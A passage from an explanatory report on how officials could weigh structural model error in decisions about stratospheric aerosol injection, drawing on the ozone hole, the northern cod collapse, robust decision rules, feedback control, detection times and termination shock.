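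Averaging involves value judgements too. Each figure in the three-structure table combines gains and losses for different people, and a different weighting might change the 6 for the staged start to a 2. Economic models also need a discount rate, which sets how much future benefits count today. When Rennels and colleagues repeated their analysis with a higher rate, the optimal paths generally became less strict, but the robust path still involved rapid cuts.

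### Caution and worst cases

Rules based on the worst case can make people too cautious. The maximin rule always does this in the three-structure example, and minimax regret does so when an extreme structure dominates. Lempert and colleagues list several faults of minimax regret that Savage himself described. It can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters, it ignores how many people hold a view, and group members can manipulate it by misstating their beliefs.

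For these reasons, Lempert and colleagues look for an option with low regret in most futures, describe the futures in which it fails, and ask how likely those would have to be to change the choice, rather than applying the rule mechanically. They still chose their safety-valve strategy although it failed badly in 51 futures. Considering regret can favour doing more as well as doing less. In the emissions study, it favoured faster action because the options that did little had the highest regrets.

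### Model averaging as an alternative

Some statisticians would say that Bayesian averaging can do all of this. Kaptein proves that averaging over rival structures gives the best decisions in several well-defined cases. Averaging can also support cautious choices. By expected value, full deployment is better only while the probability of C is below 14 per cent, so an official who gives C a 20 per cent probability would choose the staged start. If the official also counts losses as twice as important as gains, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent.

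Robust decision making is closer to Bayesian decision analysis than supporters of either method sometimes suggest. Lempert and colleagues describe robust decision making as consistent with Bayesian theory but reversed in practice, because it assigns probabilities at the end instead of the beginning. By then, the analysts have usually narrowed a long list of uncertainties to the one or two that matter for the choice.

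The US Congress's 2007 debate over whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance shows the practical benefit. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the likelihood of a very large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover mattered most. The guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero, and Congress renewed it.

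The mistake was to fix an uncertain factor at a single value. A careful Bayesian analysis could have avoided this and reached the same conclusion by giving each level of compensation a probability. But someone would have had to supply those probabilities, and members of Congress could have argued about them indefinitely. RAND's chart showed them that most plausible values led to the same answer.

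Averaging is better when good evidence supports the probabilities, as with the frequency of large volcanic eruptions. When observations cannot yet distinguish between rival structures, the official should ask for the table of regrets and the break-even probabilities. A briefing on the three-structure example would recommend the staged start, state that full deployment is better only if the probability of C is below about 14 per cent, and give the evidence for and against C.

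## Allowing for errors that no available model contains

Comparing all the available models would not have protected the ozone layer in the early 1980s, because they all left out the process that mattered most.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

Stratospheric ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA. In the 1970s, chemists realised that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, carry chlorine up to the ozone layer. In 1982, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that 5 to 9 per cent of the world's ozone would disappear in 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate, as Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014) recount in *The Antarctic ozone hole*. Scientists expected the first losses about 40 kilometres up. Three years later, a British team reported that October ozone above its Antarctic station had already fallen by about 30 per cent. These losses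 were at a much lower altitude than scientists had expected.

In the models, most of the chlorine was locked up in two compounds that don't react with ozone. Over Antarctica in winter, the stratosphere cools below −80°C and thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the two compounds into chlorine gas, which weak spring sunlight splits into atoms. These atoms destroy 1 to 2 per cent of the ozone a day, and by early October almost none is left between 16 and 20 kilometres. Explorers had reported the clouds around 1900, but nobody had understood their importance to the chemistry.

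The models were right about the process they contained. Solomon (1999) reports that ozone near 40 kilometres had fallen by about 10 per cent, as predicted. Earlier measurements would not have exposed the omission either. Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator of the treaty that limited CFCs, writes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, before it had any visible effect on ozone. During the treaty talks, the UNEP secretariat convened experts to compare several ozone models on a standard set of control strategies, but comparing models cannot reveal chemistry that is missing from all of them.

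*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, by the NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018), reports that satellite software flagged the low readings because they fell below the range it could process reliably. Staff noticed within hours of processing the data in June 1984. This corrects a well-known story, which Benedick also repeats, that the computers automatically rejected the readings as errors. Staff then checked the readings against a trusted instrument at the South Pole, which showed normal values about twice as high. RealClimate explains that the instrument's values were wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels. NASA had to wait for the next season's data to confirm the loss.

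Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while most scientists still regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly. Within six months, new measurements confirmed that CFCs were responsible and that the models behind the treaty had underestimated the damage. The negotiators had designed the treaty for regular scientific review so that governments could tighten it, and governments eventually extended it from 8 chemicals to more than 90. Even so, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066, according to Carbon News.

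The same chemistry matters for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) because sulphate droplets provide more surfaces for these reactions. Scientists now know about the process, yet at least one model used to study SAI's effect on ozone did not apply it to the injected particles.

### The collapse of northern cod

Unlike the ozone modelers, who had no warning from their models, fisheries scientists studying the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador had conflicting evidence for years and combined it into one estimate. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, government scientists who worked on the assessments, describes what went wrong. It was published in 1991, a year before the fishery closed.

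The assessors estimated the stock from the catch rates of commercial boats and from research surveys. The surveys always gave the lower figure. The assessors had no justification for giving either measure more weight, and they usually chose a figure about halfway between. Catch rates had more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleets had become more efficient. Then the 1986 survey found far more cod than before. The assessors suspected, probably rightly, that cold water had made the two previous surveys too low, but they also trusted the new result, which was much too high. In 1987 they estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990, the estimate for the same fish was about 40 per cent lower.

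The government had a warning before then, in early 1989, when a revised assessment implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes under the usual rule. The government set the limit at 235,000 tonnes. In July 1992 it banned commercial cod fishing. According to Schrank and Roy, the minister blamed mainly ecological factors and said a two-year ban would be enough. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024.

Scientists still disagree about how much the assessments contributed to the collapse. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, argue that optimistic assessments can lead to overfishing by raising catch limits. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (2005) cautions that the data do not support every lesson drawn from the collapse. More cod also began dying of causes other than fishing, which scientists could not have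 predicted even from a perfect count of the cod in 1989. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality rose from a rate below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. Without fishing, at least 67 per cent of the cod would survive a year at the earlier rate, and 8 per cent would at the peak. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991, but the causes of the cod deaths are still not fully understood.

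The current assessment also has conflicting data: fishers have returned fewer tags from marked cod than the catches and surveys imply, and nobody knows why. The assessors left out tagging data from 2020 onwards because those data kept changing the estimates of past stock size. Fishing now takes only about 4 per cent of the stock a year, so there is much more room for error than in the 1980s. But a reviewer should still treat a conflict between data sources as a possible sign of structural error until someone explains it, because averaging the sources or dropping one only hides the conflict.

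### The probability that an argument is flawed

Neither case gives a probability that today's models have missed something, but an official can include a rough one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the harm, its full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

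Suppose a model puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. The official thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent risk of disaster if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The risk is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the model's calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

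This correction matters most when the calculated risk is very small. The same allowance would change a calculated risk of 10 per cent by less than 0.1 percentage points. In general, an error could as easily make the true risk lower as higher, but when the calculated risk is one in a million, almost any other value is higher.

Ord and colleagues judge how likely a flaw is by looking at how often experts make mistakes elsewhere. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. An influential safety argument for a particle collider in New York had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. The collider had run for five years before two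 researchers found and corrected a gap in that argument.

Experts who understood the underlying theory have also made wrong predictions because their models left out a process. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because their model did not include the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

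None of these rates comes from AI-built climate models. The uniform-warming tests are a closer comparison, and in them three of the eight AI models wrongly simulated cooling over land when the ocean warmed. Assuming a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw would be far too optimistic for an emulator that nobody had tested outside its training conditions.

The risk *if* the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. An official can avoid guessing it by working backwards from an acceptable total. If the official will accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of severe monsoon failure and puts the chance of a serious flaw at 5 per cent, the risk of monsoon failure if there is a flaw must be below 2 per cent. The developers then have to explain why a serious error would so rarely lead to that harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have only rough and contested probabilities, and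 must use them when a choice is unavoidable.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the first example falls to about two in a million. If a flaw in the first argument has a 50 per cent chance of also undermining the second, the total risk is about one in 20,000. Arguments that rely on the same code base or training set could easily be that dependent.

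### Penalising distance from the listed models

Ord and colleagues' formula adjusts one probability, while economists have developed rules that adjust the value of each option for the possibility that every listed model is wrong. In Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's application of robust control to economics, the decision-maker starts with one model and imagines an opponent who can replace its probabilities with less favorable ones. The opponent faces a penalty that grows as these probabilities move further from the model's, which limits how bad the imagined case can get.

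Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend this to a list of models and show which principles of choice lead to it. The value of an option is:

V = the minimum, over all probabilities p, of [average benefit under p + λ × R(p, nearest listed model)]

R is relative entropy, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. For a single event with probability q in the listed model and p in the imagined case:

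R = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. A low λ means the decision-maker has little trust in the listed models, because the imagined case can then move far from them cheaply.

In an invented example, full deployment of SAI brings a benefit of 10 if the monsoon holds and −20 if it fails. A small programme brings 6 if the monsoon holds and −3 if it fails. The two listed models put the probability of failure at 1 per cent and 5 per cent. The calculation starts from 5 per cent because the higher probability is worse for both options.

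Suppose λ is 20 and the opponent raises the probability of failure under full deployment from 5 to 20 per cent. The average benefit falls from 8.5 to 4, R is 0.14, and the penalty adds back 2.8, for a total of 6.8. Raising the probability to 50 per cent cuts the average benefit to −5 but adds back 16.6, for a total of 11.6. The lowest total is just under 6.8, at a failure probability of about 19 per cent. The formula −λ ln(average of e^(−benefit/λ)) gives this minimum directly, with the average taken using the listed model's probabilities.

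| | λ infinite | λ = 20 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 8.5 | 6.8 | −5.3 |
| Small programme | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Failure probability in the worst case for full deployment | 5% | 19% | 96% |

Full deployment is better than the small programme only when λ is above about 13.6. When λ is infinite, the rule becomes maximin across the listed models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this attitude neutral towards misspecification, because it allows for doubt only about which listed model is right.

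The theory does not set the value of λ, which describes how much the decision-maker fears that the models are wrong. In economic applications, Hansen and Sargent often choose it by checking whether the available data could distinguish the imagined case from the listed model. If the data would already have ruled out a case, there is less reason to fear it. This test excludes little for SAI, since nobody has observed decades of injection. It is more useful to report the value of λ at which the decision changes, along with the worst-case failure probability at that value. Here the decision changes at 13.6, where the worst case for full deployment has a failure probability of about 32 per cent. The official can then ask whether the evidence makes an error of that size credible.

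The rule allows for wrong probabilities but not for events that every listed model treats as impossible, which is a serious limitation. With relative entropy, the penalty for such events is infinite. If both models gave monsoon failure a probability of zero, full deployment would score 10 however low λ was. The analysts have to add such events themselves, for example by giving a severe regional drought a small probability even if no model produces one.

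### Info-gap theory and its critics

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for cases where nobody can say how wrong an estimate may be. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable result, then works out how wrong the best estimate could be before each option would fall short of that minimum. The option that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

If p is the probability of failure in the monsoon example, the average benefit is 10 − 30p for full deployment and 6 − 9p for the small programme. Suppose the best estimate of p is 5 per cent. If the official requires an average benefit of at least 4, full deployment is acceptable up to a failure probability of 20 per cent and the small programme up to 22 per cent. If the requirement is 5, the limits are 17 per cent for full deployment and 11 per cent for the small programme, so full deployment is now more robust. The ranking depends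 on the requirement, which the official has to justify separately.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised the theory for years. He argues that it is a form of maximin applied around one estimate, and that under severe uncertainty this estimate may be far from the truth. An option can do well everywhere near a bad estimate and still fail under the true conditions. Ben-Haim replies that users of the method need only ask how much error an option can tolerate, without naming a worst case.

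Sniedovich's objection is strong when an analyst decides from the ranking alone. The tolerance is still useful if someone compares it with the size of past errors. For northern cod, a catch limit would have needed to be safe even if the stock was 40 per cent smaller than estimated. SAI has no record of similar estimates to show how large the error might be.

### Guarantees that rest on a world model

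Some AI safety researchers want mathematical guarantees that an AI system will not cause harm. An official might encounter such a guarantee if developers proposed that an AI system control the injections. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a general framework with three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

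This kind of guarantee gives the first part of Ord and colleagues' formula, the risk if the argument is sound. A mathematically correct proof based on the 1982 ozone models could still have missed the ozone hole.

The framework's world model can be incomplete as long as it covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates what could happen. For example, instead of predicting the size of sulphate droplets, the model could allow any typical radius from 0.2 to 1 micrometre, and the verifier would check the plan for all of them. This can protect against an error in a known process, but it helps less when the process itself is unknown. Without knowing about cloud chemistry, a modeller in 1982 could have allowed for the ozone hole only by assuming that far more of the chlorine might attack ozone, which would probably have looked absurdly pessimistic. If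 a world model allows for everything imaginable, the verifier may reject every useful plan.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their predictor assigns a starting probability to each theory on a list and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Before an action, it estimates how likely harm is under each theory. It then evaluates the action cautiously by giving weight to theories that predict harm, even if they are not the most probable.

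The guarantee depends on a fact about Bayesian updating. If the true theory is on the list, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore:

true risk of harm ≤ largest value of (theory's current probability × its predicted risk) / (δ × true theory's starting probability)

Suppose δ is 5 per cent, the true theory had a starting probability of 10 per cent, and the largest product for any theory is 0.00005. The limit is then 0.00005/(0.05 × 0.1), or 1 per cent. If the true theory had started at 0.1 per cent, the limit would be 100 per cent, which is no help. If it was not on the list, there is no limit. The official doesn't know which theory is true, so someone has to assume a minimum for its starting probability.

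Critics can object that this assumes away the hardest part of the problem. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues doubt that decision-makers usually have the correct model among their hypotheses, and they compare such a model to the phoenix, which everyone says exists but nobody can find. A defender can reply that an AI system could generate far more theories than people can, so that at least one would be close to the truth. But a longer list leaves less starting probability for each theory, which weakens the guarantee. AI systems may also generate much the same theories, as they did in the El Niño exercise.

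Both ideas have led to research programmes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, initially under Dalrymple. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts instead of pursuing goals, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. The two 2024 papers offer a framework and theorems, but neither provides a way to prove that a climate model includes everything relevant. If a developer offers a guarantee for an SAI controller, the official should ask which effects the world model covers and add an allowance for the rest.

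### Precaution when refusal also carries risk

Many people would respond to this by invoking the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a version of it at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

The Montreal Protocol is a good example of the principle. When governments signed it, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. Benedick emphasises that governments accepted real costs to prevent a danger that was still theoretical. If they had waited for the models to be right, there would have been more chlorine in the air by the time they acted.

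Precaution can also depend on the models it is meant to guard against. Under Canada's precautionary approach to fisheries, managers must progressively reduce catches when a stock falls below an upper threshold and keep fishing as low as possible when it falls below a lower one, according to a government briefing published by FisheryProgress (2024). A model sets both thresholds. In its 2024 cod assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada used a revised model that left estimates of the stock since 1983 largely unchanged. But the previous lower threshold was about 40 per cent higher than the new one, and the revision moved the stock out of the most dangerous category. In its 2026 assessment, the department puts the stock in the healthy zone but acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the amount of fish alone would justify. In June 2026, the government raised the quota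 from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). The increase may well be safe, but a reviewer should know how much of the improvement in status came from moving the threshold.

With CFCs and cod, the cautious choice was to do less of something people were already doing. The cautious choice is less clear with SAI. Injection might set off a process that no model contains, and so might the warming it is meant to prevent. The Rio wording could support either refusing the intervention or approving it, depending on which damage the reader has in mind.

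An official can apply the flawed-argument formula both to using SAI and to refusing it. Suppose models put the risk of a regional catastrophe at one in a million with SAI and one in a thousand without it, which makes refusal a thousand times as dangerous. Now suppose each argument has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe if it is. The total risks are about 0.10 per cent with SAI and 0.20 per cent without it, so refusal is only about twice as dangerous. If a flaw in the SAI argument carried a 4 per cent risk instead, SAI would be slightly more dangerous than refusal.

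The two allowances need not be equal, but making only one of them would be selective rather than cautious. Scientists have watched the planet warm for decades and can study warmer periods in the distant past, but they have never observed sustained injection, which is a reason to make a larger allowance for SAI. On the other hand, SAI would be used to keep temperatures closer to those already observed, while unchecked warming would take the climate further outside that range.

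Taken too far, this reasoning could block any action, because a critic can always imagine a disaster. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody has a plausible mechanism by which that could destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would, and the two risks cancel out. SAI is different because there are plausible mechanisms for serious harm whether or not it is used. The official should therefore ask anyone who warns of an unmodelled disaster, on either side, to name a mechanism and some evidence for it. However, nobody could have met this standard for the ozone hole in 1982. For harms that nobody can yet describe, the official has to limit how much damage an error could do before someone notices it.

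## Starting small, measuring the effect and being able to stop

An operator could try to limit that damage by starting with a small intervention, enlarging it slowly and watching the results. With stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), the operator could inject more if the planet cooled less than a model predicted, and stop if the injections caused harm. Correcting the amount of cooling is fairly easy in simulations. Noticing harm is much harder, and stopping becomes more dangerous as the programme grows.

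### How a controller corrects for a wrong model

A thermostat can hold a house at 20°C even if nobody has measured how well the walls keep in heat, because it turns the heating up when the house is too cold and down when it is too warm. Engineers call this feedback control, and climate researchers use it in simulations of SAI.

*First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller that tried to keep the global temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles at their 2020 values. Every simulated year, it compared all three with those values and adjusted the amount of sulphur dioxide released at 15° and 30° north and south. Raising the total cools the whole planet, and shifting sulphur between latitudes changes which regions cool most.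 The controller met all three targets in a high-emissions scenario that ran to 2099. In the last year it injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about two and a half times as much as the Pinatubo eruption released.

An operator can still reach a cooling target when the model's prediction of cooling per tonne is badly wrong, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model predicts 0.1°C of cooling for every million tonnes injected per year, but the real figure is half that. The operator wants 0.4°C of cooling and starts with 4 million tonnes per year. Each year, the controller measures how far the temperature is above the target and raises the annual injection by 10 million tonnes per degree, which would close the gap if the model were right.

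| Year | Injection (million tonnes) | Cooling (°C) | Still above target (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| *Eventually* | *8.0* | *0.400* | *0* |

The model's error slows the approach to the target but doesn't change the final temperature. A fixed schedule of 4 million tonnes would have achieved only half the intended cooling.

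The example assumes that the climate responds at once and that temperatures never vary by chance. MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system resulting from closed-loop control*, dropped both assumptions and still found that a factor-of-two error in effectiveness changed the response time but not the final temperature. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit Feedback and the Management of Uncertainty in Meeting Climate Objectives*, tested a controller in a second climate model that stood in for the real world. The controller met the target with much less error than a schedule fixed in advance.

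Natural variability limits how fast a controller can work. If El Niño warms the planet for a year, the controller adds sulphur, but the extra cooling may arrive after El Niño has ended and temperatures have fallen, which makes the natural swings larger. In the 2013 study, a controller that made decisions every year needed at least 3.4 years to remove about two-thirds of an error without amplifying natural swings by more than 20 per cent. With decisions every two years, it needed 6.3 years. Waiting longer between decisions, whether for more data or for political debate, therefore makes the temperature harder to control.

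### What the controller leaves uncorrected

A controller acts only on the quantities it measures. In the 2017 simulation, the targets were annual average temperatures, so summers became too cool and winters stayed too warm. Rainfall, which was not a target, fell below its 2020 level. Adding targets helps only up to a point. MacMartin, Irvine and colleagues (2019), in *Technical characteristics of a solar geoengineering deployment and implications for governance*, explain that changing the latitudes of injection gives an operator at least three independent ways to shape the climate, but nobody could set temperature and rainfall separately for each country.

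A controller may be unable to correct an error even when it can be measured. Henry, Haywood and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of UKESM1 and CESM2 simulations*, ran the same controller in two climate models. It met its three targets in CESM2, but in UKESM1 the Arctic stayed too warm. In UKESM1, sulphur released at 15° north has nearly the same effect on temperatures as sulphur released at 30° north, so shifting the injection between these latitudes changes little. After 2055, the controller kept increasing the share at 15° north to correct a growing imbalance between the hemispheres, with hardly any effect. By 2070, the southern hemisphere received 82 per cent of the injection in CESM2 and 27 per cent in UKESM1. An operator would discover only during deployment which of these patterns, if either, suited the real climate.

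Delayed harm is a separate problem. Suppose ten years of injection weaken an ocean current, and the weakening takes another ten years to affect rainfall. The controller would keep the temperature on target throughout, and the programme might have doubled in size before anyone noticed the harm.

Feedback can also conceal a structural error. In the worked example, global temperature ends exactly on target, but the stratosphere receives twice as much sulphur as planned. An official who sees only the temperature record would conclude that the model had been right. One possible reason for the extra sulphur is that the particles have grown too large. Reflective warns that injecting more to compensate for this would change the heating of the stratosphere and therefore the regional climate below. The operator should therefore treat the amount of sulphur needed as a warning sign, even when temperature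 is on target.

### How long it takes to detect an effect

A simple calculation shows why small programmes are hard to assess. Suppose the average global temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, and someone compares n years before injection with n years after it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a cooling of Δ to equal two standard errors:

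n = 8σ² / Δ²

If σ is 0.12°C and the cooling is 0.1°C, n is 8 × 0.0144 / 0.01, or about 11.5 years for each period. Doubling the cooling to 0.2°C cuts n to a quarter of that, about 2.9 years, and a cooling of 0.5°C cuts it to about half a year.

The formula's estimates are too short because it treats each year as independent, although warm and cool years tend to cluster, ignores the continuing warming from greenhouse gases, and assumes that the full cooling arrives immediately. The half-year figure is also only a rough guide because the formula uses annual averages. If the true cooling equals two standard errors, the measured difference has only an even chance of exceeding that threshold. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting 0.1°C, each period would have to last about 23 years.

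Regional effects take longer to detect because local weather varies more. MacMartin and colleagues examined a simulation in which SAI held the climate at 2020 temperatures while emissions rose steeply. The change in the trend of global temperature became statistically significant after about 10 years. The change in South Asian temperature took 20 years to become significant, and the change in annual rainfall there was still not significant in 2100. They point out that a change so hard to detect must be small compared with natural variability, so it may do little harm. This is reassuring about average rainfall, but less so about rare droughts and floods, which can do great damage before there have been enough of them to detect a change.

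*Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, November 2026) examines whether observers could tell *which* kind of SAI was under way. The researchers compared five strategies in CESM2. One injected at the equator, three at matching latitudes north and south of it, and one at several latitudes with the three-target controller. All began in 2035 and aimed for the same global temperature. For each strategy, the researchers trained a statistical classifier on two simulations and tested it on a third, using yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice.

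The classifiers that combined all three kinds of data could reliably distinguish the strategies after 8 to 14 years. In its best year, the most accurate one identified 13 of 15 cases. Global temperature alone never worked, because every strategy held it at the same level. These times are uncertain, since changing one technical setting moved the best classifier's result from 8 years to as few as 4 or as many as 14. Detecting whether SAI is happening at all is easier and takes less time. Petchetti and Visioni cite an earlier study in the same model where this was possible after about five years.

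These times are probably optimistic for the real world. The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on the same climate model, so the test involved no structural error. An official would have to train a classifier on imperfect models and apply it to the real climate. The classifiers also only had to choose among five known patterns, which is easier than detecting a harm that no model predicted.

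### Small tests and full-scale tests

Robock, Bunzl and colleagues gave two reasons in 2010 why a full test of stratospheric aerosol injection amounts to deployment. First, a small release can show how new droplets form, but not how existing ones grow under continuous injection. Testing that growth requires an existing layer of droplets, which winds would spread around the world. Second, the climate's response would be lost in natural variability unless the injection was large and lasted about a decade.

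Supporters of field research reply that much of the uncertainty concerns particles and chemistry, which smaller experiments can measure directly. They also favour increasing the injection gradually, so that surprises appear while the disturbance is still small. MacMartin and colleagues make both points, but they agree with Robock's group that a test able to measure how regional temperature and rainfall respond would be practically equivalent to deployment. They add that even deployment would probably be too weak in its early years to settle many questions quickly. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the smaller experiments are worth.

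Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* estimates the reduction from two experiments. It takes the present range for cooling per million tonnes a year to be 0.07 to 0.17°C.

The smaller one would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide per flight and follow the particles for up to a month. Reflective estimates its value in three steps:

1. Differences in the aerosol optical depth (AOD) that each tonne produces account for 54 per cent of the variance in cooling per tonne. Particle size accounts for 74 per cent of that, so it contributes about 40 per cent of the total.
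2. Measurements during the first month would remove about 60 per cent of the uncertainty about particle size.
3. The experiment would therefore remove 0.4 × 0.6, or about a quarter, of the total.

The second step relies partly on a subjective estimate by Reflective's scientists that the flights would halve the uncertainty about the largest particles, but those particles might become too dilute to measure. The result is also expressed as a share of the variance. A 24 per cent fall in the variance narrows the range by only about 13 per cent, which an official would barely notice.

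The larger experiment would release about 25,000 tonnes in one hemisphere over a season each year for several years. It could show how long the particles stay up, where they travel and how large they eventually become. Reflective estimates that it would narrow the range by at most two-thirds. The remaining uncertainty is about how strongly the climate responds to a known layer of particles, which the experiment would not measure. At 0.1°C per million tonnes, 25,000 tonnes a year would cool the planet by 0.0025°C, which would take about 18,000 years to detect according to the detection formula.

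Neither estimate includes the value of discovering a process that all the models lack. This may be the best argument for the experiments, because only real measurements could reveal such a process. However, opposition has led researchers to cancel even smaller field trials. Even a successful experiment would justify more confidence only in the steps it measured, from the release of sulphur to the formation of a reflective layer.

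### Termination shock

Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow a sudden end to injection. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the masking effect would disappear within one to three years. The surface would take longer to warm fully, because the ocean absorbs heat slowly.

The simple ocean model from the 2013 feedback study gives a rough estimate of how fast the planet would warm after injection stops. Suppose the particles hold back warming that would eventually reach 1°C, and their effect falls by about two-thirds in the first year after injection stops. The planet then warms by about 0.1°C after one year, 0.2°C after two and 0.4°C after five. That is an average of 0.8°C per decade, three or four times the recent rate of global warming. Larger programmes would cause faster rebounds. In *Transient climate–carbon simulations of planetary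 geoengineering* (2007), Matthews and Caldeira simulated a programme that masked the warming from continually rising emissions. After the programme failed, the simulated planet warmed at up to 20 times the actual rate at the time of the paper.

Researchers disagree more about how likely such a stop is than about what would follow. Parker and Irvine argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that people have overestimated the danger. They conclude that if a few powerful countries ran the programme together and kept spare equipment, it could survive all but the most extreme catastrophes. A short interruption would matter little, since the existing particles would stay up for months.

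Yahav and colleagues also propose reserves but consider operational failures inevitable over several decades. They list grounded aircraft, broken supply chains and political crises among the possible causes. Parker and Irvine's argument is convincing for brief technical failures but weaker for a war or an economic collapse, which could also destroy the spare capacity and leave countries less able to cope with rapid warming. The argument also depends on governments maintaining expensive reserves for generations.

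If stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) masked only 0.1°C of warming, it could be stopped safely, because an abrupt stop would bring back at most about 0.1°C. But detecting even the global cooling from a programme that small could take more than a decade, and most of its effects on climate would be too small to detect. A programme large enough to reveal those effects quickly would be dangerous to stop.

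### A company's proposed safety requirements

In April 2026, Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, published numerical limits for an SAI system. They work for Stardust, a company that is developing one. It plans to use manufactured solid particles instead of sulphate, and the paper says that the requirements guide its own research. Several would be useful to any reviewer:

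- The operator can predict how much sunlight the particles reflect to within 10 per cent, averaged over a month and about 1,000 kilometres, and can change it within a month.
- After injection stops, the particles' effect falls by about two-thirds in a year and is negligible after about five. The operator can also reduce it gradually over up to a decade.
- The lower stratosphere over the tropics warms by no more than 1.5°C.
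- Average ozone outside the polar regions changes by no more than 1 Dobson unit, about 0.3 per cent.

The last two limits would be harder to meet with sulphate than with inert particles, because sulphate affects stratospheric temperature and ozone. That doesn't make the limits wrong, but a government that adopted them unchanged would be using rules written by a potential supplier.

The ozone limit is also hard to enforce. Waxman and colleagues say they chose requirements that current or near-future methods could verify, but they acknowledge that the ozone limit is slightly below what instruments can currently measure. They leave the verification method, and how much confidence it should provide, to later work.

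Their trial phase starts with amounts too small to affect the climate noticeably, and the operator infers from the particles how much sunlight they reflect. The operator would then increase the effect to about 0.3 watts per square metre to confirm it directly from space. In the climate model used for the 2013 feedback study, an effect of that size would eventually cool the planet by about 0.25°C. An official should therefore review this "pilot" as a climate intervention.

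The most important limitation is that the requirements cover the particle layer and not the climate's response to it. Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the layer does not eliminate the climatic risks. A system could meet every requirement and still disrupt a monsoon through a process that no model contains.

### A plan for adjusting and stopping

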